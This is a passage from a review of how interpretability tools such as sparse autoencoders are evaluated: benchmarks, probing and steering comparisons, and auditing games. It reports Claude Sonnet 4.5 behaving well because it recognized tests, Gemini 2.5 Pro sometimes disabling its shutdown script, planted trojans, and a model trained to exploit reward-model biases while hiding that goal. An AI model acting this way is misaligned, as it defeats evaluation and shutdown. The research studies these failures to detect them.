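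Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, produced the most striking result. Their first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages the SAE to keep latents for general concepts as well as specific ones. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, but at the usual values of L0 they did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. With more latents, SAEs of every design generally improved on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most got worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs, however, generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

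Ranking the designs by the old trade-off would not have put Matryoshka SAEs first, even though they did best at separating concepts. Their lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on the smaller Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. Two of SAEBench's developers had also co-written a paper on Matryoshka SAEs.

SAEBench compares SAEs with each other but doesn't establish whether an SAE is the right tool. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, and MIB found that SAE latents did worse than raw neurons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in 2025 after poor results on practical tasks.

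An early result also raised doubts about TPP. SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a random version of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. The researchers advised against reading this as a fault, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the scores may not be comparable. But a lower starting accuracy also leaves less to lose, so it isn't obvious why it would raise the score.

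### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

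TopK's near-perfect result shows that the easier version was solvable, so an impossible task can't explain the other designs' poorer results. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still learn the wrong features. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network, and TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations.

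For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues adapted the idea behind the randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained SAEs with one part frozen at random values. In one version they froze the decoder, so the latents' directions were random. In another they froze the encoder, so what activated each latent was largely random. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or more, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

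| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also came close on automated interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The researchers conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this overstates the result, because the closest baseline differs from measure to measure and none comes close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The measures do distinguish fully trained SAEs from the baselines, but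 the margins are small considering how much of the baselines is random.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated feature, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This extra freedom can explain only part of the result, because the SAE still scored 0.681 on RAVEL and 0.637 on probing when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity with an unrelated feature to about 0.31.

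### Running the same test again

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin helped build. The audit covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the probe's settings by testing them on held-out data.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. The number in brackets is how many latents the test uses or ablates.

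| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes (5 latents) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (1 latent) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP (50 latents) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 5% level. If a single score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s were known exactly, the gap would have to be 1.96 times that. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the multiplier rises to 2.776, which makes the smallest significant gap 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s. For TPP with 50 latents, s is 0.021, so the gap must be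 at least about 0.083.

The threshold of 0.083 is almost as large as the score. If one SAE scores 0.094, another would have to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 before a researcher could call them different. The threshold varies between SAEs. For one trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was only 0.003 and the threshold was 0.012. Researchers can also lower the threshold by averaging several runs. Automated interpretability scores look steady here partly because they average 1,000 latents, but audits have found explanation scores unreliable for single latents.

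### Scores that fall during training

A measure of SAE quality should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever the test ablated 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. These declines could mean that training left concepts less neatly separated, but reconstruction, probing accuracy and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved over the same period.

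Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that are much more alike than these, so Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, differing in one setting, with three seeds for each. For 34 scores, the audit separates the variation due to the choice of variant from that due to the seed or the point in training. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand times.

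Four of the seven are basic statistics, such as the reconstruction error and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are RAVEL's disentanglement score and sae-probes with one and five latents, at 25% to 27%. The count of seven is a little arbitrary because many of the 34 scores are the same measure at different settings. For instance, sae-probes fell below the cut-off with 2, 10 or 16 latents.

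The four variants may also be almost equally good. A fair measure would then give them similar scores, but it couldn't guide a choice between them. The measures agreed more on how to rank very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) than on how to rank the similar variants (0.08). If someone tests such variants only once, the winner on SCR or TPP depends mostly on the seed.

### Checking the measures against known features

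To test whether the scores reflect an SAE's true quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had introduced earlier in 2026. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Many of these features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, and some features are much more common than others.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs, and measured their true quality by pairing latents with known features and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between this average and artificial versions of three SAEBench measures.

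| Measure | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With 100 or more latents, SCR tends to give better SAEs lower scores. It looks acceptable with 10 latents, although a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In variants of the artificial data, the correlation between 10-latent SCR scores and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. TPP scores with 10 latents were unrelated to quality. Their correlation with quality was higher, at 0.42, in a control that used rarer features, which the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn.

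Sparse probing tracked quality best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability this way because both need real text.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. The evidence supports this, but sae-probes does not test whether latents have the right decoder directions. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Ordinary sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed either, since all three depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and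 SCR from 0.208 to about zero.

Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the six that would detect that an SAE has the wrong directions, although the reconstruction error would also reveal it. Such errors matter because people use the directions for steering. A random SAE with a matching L0 also scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so a similar score may be weak evidence that an SAE is good.

The audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they led. It casts less doubt on their results on sparse probing and RAVEL. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, which is meant to diagnose one particular fault.

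### Concept labels and edited photographs

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues returned to the idea of an answer key, this time for image models. They used photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes, such as a striped belly, and photographs of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each label, they searched for a group of up to three latents that were together active on the photographs with that label. The matching score is the F1 of these groups, averaged over the labels. A larger dictionary produces more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

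A latent can match a label by coincidence. For example, one that responds to reeds may match "striped belly" if birds with striped bellies usually appear among reeds. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute or object changed. Their second measure, TAPAScore, is the average change in how often the latents matched to the added attribute are active, minus the average change for those matched to the removed one. If an edit turns solid bellies into striped ones, and the "striped" latents go from active in 20% of the pictures to 60% while the "solid" latents go from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

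Both measures fell sharply when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. Three existing measures for image models didn't reliably fall, and one of them gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. The comparison didn't include SAEBench's measures, so it doesn't show that the new measures are better than RAVEL or sae-probes. The new measures also need labelled images, and they can only be as good as the labels.

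The edited photographs showed why matching labels isn't enough. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped steeply. Latents in the larger SAEs matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. On the everyday scenes, the two measures had almost no correlation for groups of latents and a negative correlation for single ones.

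## Asking whether the tools beat simple methods on practical tasks

While SAEBench compares SAEs with each other, several groups in 2025 tested whether SAEs are worth using at all. They picked a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests or making a model talk about baseball, and checked whether SAEs did better than a strong baseline. Researchers can check whether a detector catches harmful requests without knowing how the model represents harm, so they can run this kind of test without a correct explanation to compare against. However, the test only measures usefulness, and a method can be useful without giving a faithful explanation.

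### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put much of their effort into SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods can't. They tested this by trying to recognize requests with a harmful purpose from the activations of a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters.

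The training set mixed harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers surrounded some harmful requests with text meant to get past the model's safety training. They made others innocent but kept the alarming wording, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A second test set came from different collections and used different alterations, so a detector that had learned quirks of the training prompts would do badly on it.

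A dense linear probe, which uses all the activations at one point in the model, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted test set. A probe that used only the single best latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted set.

The researchers had predicted the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns. They suspected that their SAEs' training data contained too few real conversations, so they fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

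Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the shifted set. They couldn't tell what else had gone wrong. The SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. In the second case, even a perfect SAE could lose to a dense probe.

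### A broader comparison of probes

SAEs might just be badly suited to harmful requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. Two of the researchers also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

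Their SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five methods that work on the model's raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They asked whether a researcher who already had those five would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that scores best on validation data, and only that method's test score counts.

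This rule guards against choosing a method after seeing the test results. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone with both would choose the SAE probe and get a test score of 0.87 instead of 0.89. In practice, with plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

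Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for conditions in which SAEs should have an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average benefit in any of these settings. On eight datasets with shifted test data, they often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all, which a label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden.

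An earlier Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such an advantage can arise. When their SAE probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

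They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Over the same period, researchers steadily improved the SAEs' trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

Probing only reads a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs are good for changing a model's behaviour by comparing them with other ways of making it bring up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison used two sizes of Gemma 2 at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's written descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

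For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, which the researchers paired with 72 that didn't. The supervised methods trained on these. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

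score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so pushing so hard that the model produces gibberish doesn't pay. AxBench also includes a detection test, which measures by AUROC how well each method recognizes texts containing the concept. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
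|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

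Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, beat every other method at steering, although ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, came close on the smaller model. Difference in means did better than SAEs on both tests. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, which takes almost no computation.

As the two SAE rows show, choosing a latent using the training texts instead of its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many descriptions must have pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the automated descriptions. Still, counting words did about as well as the better-chosen latents, perhaps because the artificial texts repeat telltale words.

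Methods that were better at detection weren't better at steering. Linear probes, for example, were among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing what activates a latent from how the latent affects the output. One latent is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another, whose direction promotes "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The researchers amplify each latent once on a neutral prompt, check whether the words it should promote become more likely, and discard it if they don't.

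On the larger Gemma model, SAEs with the filter scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs in AxBench and about 0.6 for LoRA. The same researchers' SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so a good part of the gain over AxBench came from other differences in how they steered. The comparison with LoRA also favors the filtered SAEs, because the filter drops concepts whose latents don't steer well, while the LoRA scores cover all 500 concepts.

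In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automated descriptions of latents with topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. They also found that the judge had given a concept rating of 0 to some answers that were plainly about the right topic. Their results are good evidence that AxBench understated what some latents can do. But someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among the 50 best matches, and using tagged posts gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, that they don't need labels.

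### Do explanation scores predict usefulness?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that are easier to explain are also better for steering. If so, researchers could keep using explanation scores and skip the practical test. The team trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an automated explanation score from SAEBench and a steering score from AxBench.

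Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' explanation scores and steering scores was 0.298. This means that in roughly 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better. Chance would give 50%.

Sparsity accounts for some of this agreement. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520. When the researchers compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the correlation averaged 0.17, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Noise in either score would weaken the measured correlation, so the true one may be stronger.

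Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the filter from Arad and colleagues. Among the selected latents, the correlation between explanation scores and steering performance fell to about zero, so researchers can't use a high explanation score to find the latents that steer best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem with another common shortcut, picking the latents whose activations correlate most strongly with the desired behaviour.

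### Finding what nobody thought to label

SAEs did help with checking data. While preparing their study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have done well without detecting harm. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the dense probe that later beat the SAEs.

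Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent's predictions often differed from the labels, and when they did, the labels were often wrong.

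The researchers then showed that logistic regression could have led them to the same discoveries. For instance, they ran the AI-text classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is a fair test of what the methods can do, but a less fair test of what people would have noticed, because the researchers already knew what to look for. The SAE still had one advantage on sentences with wrong labels, where its grammar latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on those labels.

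Other researchers use SAEs to suggest hypotheses about large collections of text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose someone wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks. An SAE turns each headline into a list of active latents, and a statistical model picks the latents that best predict clicks. A language model then compares headlines that strongly activate each chosen latent with headlines that don't activate it, and describes the difference. The description might be "addresses the reader directly", and the researcher can then test whether this feature predicts clicks in new data.

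The idea has spread beyond interpretability. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to describe how two datasets differ, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies latents to questions in social science. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for the writing patterns that distinguish AI-written text.

*Position* (2025) uses such cases to defend SAEs. It accepts that SAEs may be worse at probing and steering, where the method has to act on a concept someone has named beforehand, but argues that they are especially powerful for hypothesis generation, where the method has to find the concept. It concludes that the negative results shouldn't discourage researchers.

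A commenter on the Google DeepMind study raised a related objection. Given clean labelled data, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding the labelled concept, while an SAE starts with less information because its reconstruction is imperfect. The model's concept of harm may also differ slightly from the labellers'. An SAE that had learned the model's concept would then score worse than the probe, even though it would explain the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of the labels.

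The objection is strongest for the training distribution. Smith and colleagues never expected SAEs to beat simple methods there, so they added the shifted test set. SAEs also need to be compared with a baseline when they are used for discovery. In the same discussion, one of the study's defenders compared SAEs to clustering, which is useful for a first look at data but unreliable. The defender also doubted whether anyone had shown that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't use the model's internals.

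In that discussion, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed a third use, which is removing a known concept when no data isolates it. In the SAEBench task with male professors and female nurses, for instance, a person can read the descriptions of latents and switch off those about gender. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also works well on this task, but he still thinks switching off latents could matter where no such shortcut exists.

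### Google DeepMind changes direction

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. More than any single result, they were troubled that so much work had turned up so few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat a good baseline. Several of those tasks were narrow, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of code. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour but speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

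In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team turned this into a general strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Each project should instead have a "North Star", a longer-term goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, and a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. Researchers should judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

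The team based its reasoning largely on its experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, but nobody could say what a smaller reconstruction error meant unless the error reached zero. The team said it learned far more from trying to use SAEs for something. It also argued that newer models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested, while a full account of any large model is still far off.

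Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well because it recognized them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations related to being tested and subtracted it, and misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better. Here the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

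The 8% needs careful interpretation, because the direction might contain other concepts that cause bad behaviour by themselves. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but calls it an important possibility to check.

The same document recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

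Google DeepMind also warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when they find one.

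### Objections to proxy tasks

The most prominent criticism in the comments was that no one can foresee how important theories will be used. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories. A researcher who considers only projects that could plausibly be useful within ten years would never start such work. David Bau, an interpretability researcher who had commented on a draft, replied in a separate essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*.

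Google DeepMind had already acknowledged that this might be true. Its researchers disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs, but they want some of it to continue. They expect too many people to choose it, though, because it is the most enjoyable kind of work. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that confirms the findings. Researchers may continue exploring after that, as long as they choose to do so deliberately.

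The Sonnet 4.5 example itself partly supports the critics. According to Google DeepMind, that work began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey is wary of focusing on objective tasks, finding them useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. Google DeepMind replies that other researchers shouldn't count on the same success, because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

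Critics also worry that researchers will pursue task scores at the expense of understanding. The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin thinks this happened with the rise of deep learning, when AI researchers put their early aim of understanding cognition on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to uncover a goal that others have trained into a model, or make a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

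This reply removes much of the disagreement, since few defenders of curiosity-driven research object to testing predictions. But it also makes proxy tasks less useful for measuring progress. A benchmark such as AxBench gives every method the same test, so researchers can compare this year's methods with last year's. Testing a prediction made for one project can confirm that project's explanation, but it can't show whether the next explanation is better.

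Another dispute is about which models to test. One commenter argued that methods may work today only because current models don't expect them, and that researchers should train models to have the awareness they fear future models will have. One of the strategy's authors agreed that this can work for a narrow question but preferred to use real models when they show the problem, because models trained to show it may have quirks of their own.

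Google DeepMind remained involved with SAEs after publishing the new strategy. Three weeks later, on 22 December 2025, the company announced Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of SAEs for other researchers to use.

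## Finding flaws that were planted on purpose

One of Google DeepMind's examples of a good proxy task is uncovering a goal that other people have trained into a model. Such tasks can be scored because the team that altered the model knows what it changed and can check whether another team finds the change. Researchers call this kind of task an auditing game.

### How the game works

The idea comes from Chris Olah, whose interpretability team at OpenAI used the game to evaluate its own progress. *Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021) quotes a description of the game, in which one researcher modified a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher received only the modified network and had to work out what had changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that tools that reliably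 caught planted problems would also catch real ones.

Hubinger proposed a three-player version for language models. A judge writes down how the model should behave. An attacker modifies a model so that it breaks this specification, and an auditor has to describe what is wrong with it. The auditor can inspect the model's internals and run it on new inputs, but doesn't see its training data or the original model. The judge scores the description by how much of the change it captures. If the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that it talks about politics too often, the score is fairly low.

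Hubinger let the auditor run the model so that interpretability tools would help only if they revealed flaws that ordinary testing missed. He also valued the game because the auditor has to find the problem wherever it is, whereas researchers usually choose some part of a model and show that they understand it very well.

### Trojans in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned the game into a benchmark for image classifiers. The researchers planted 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong output when a trigger is present. To plant one, they added the trigger to about one in 3,000 training images, relabeled those images and trained the network a little longer. When the trigger was a natural object, they relabeled images that already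 contained it instead of adding it.

| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of the whole photograph | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object in the scene | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

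Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

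The scoring treats the whole patch as the right answer, but the network may have learned to respond to only part of it, such as the smiley's outline. A map that correctly marked only the outline would then lose points. This seems unlikely to explain why most of the methods did no better than a tool that ignores the network.

Saliency maps are also no help to someone who has no image containing the trigger. Feature-synthesis methods don't need one, because they generate images that push the network towards a chosen output. If the network labels any image containing a fork as a cicada, an image generated to produce the output "cicada" may look like a fork.

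The researchers tested nine such methods on 1,000 people. Each participant saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. The three best methods were related, and all use an image generator to design patches that fool the network. Casper had helped invent one of them, and the other two were new variants. Participants who saw images from all nine methods did best, but not by a significant margin.

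A real audit would be harder because the auditor would have to consider all 1,000 classes, whereas the researchers told each method which output to investigate. Recognizing a trigger in a list of eight is also easier than naming it without a list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. They launched a competition based on the benchmark and called for similar work on language.

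### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective. Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that imitates people's ratings of answers. The model in the game tried to exploit flaws in reward models and hid this.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's team built the model. The team first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to hide its objective. The model also acted on biases the team had left out of this later training, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

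Four teams of people investigated the model, and three of them found the objective. This was a success for auditing, but it is less clear how much interpretability contributed. Many of the training documents more or less state the objective. Marks (2025) writes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that an auditor who finds one "immediately understands most of the picture". Fabien Roger, a safety researcher who commented on the post, said that searching the training data by meaning "obviously helps a ton". Someone with access to the data could therefore find the objective without looking at the model's activations.

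Unusual prompts also revealed information about the biases. It appeared in 11.4% of samples when Marks's team had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and in 1.2% when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own answer.

Marks estimated that the model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, about 30% of which went into getting the training on synthetic documents to work. He thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months, which is still a lot of work for a test with one question.

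Nobody outside Anthropic could use the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and their colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and released it with its training data. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The copy conceals its objective better than the original, and neither kind of unusual prompt reveals it.

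Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the copy with a public SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. Among the 20 most active latents, they found one that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places, and also on the documents describing the biases. But they already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who saw it in a list might have overlooked it. They didn't test this with an auditing game.

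### Replacing the human auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Few people have the skills to play, and four teams aren't enough to show which tools helped.

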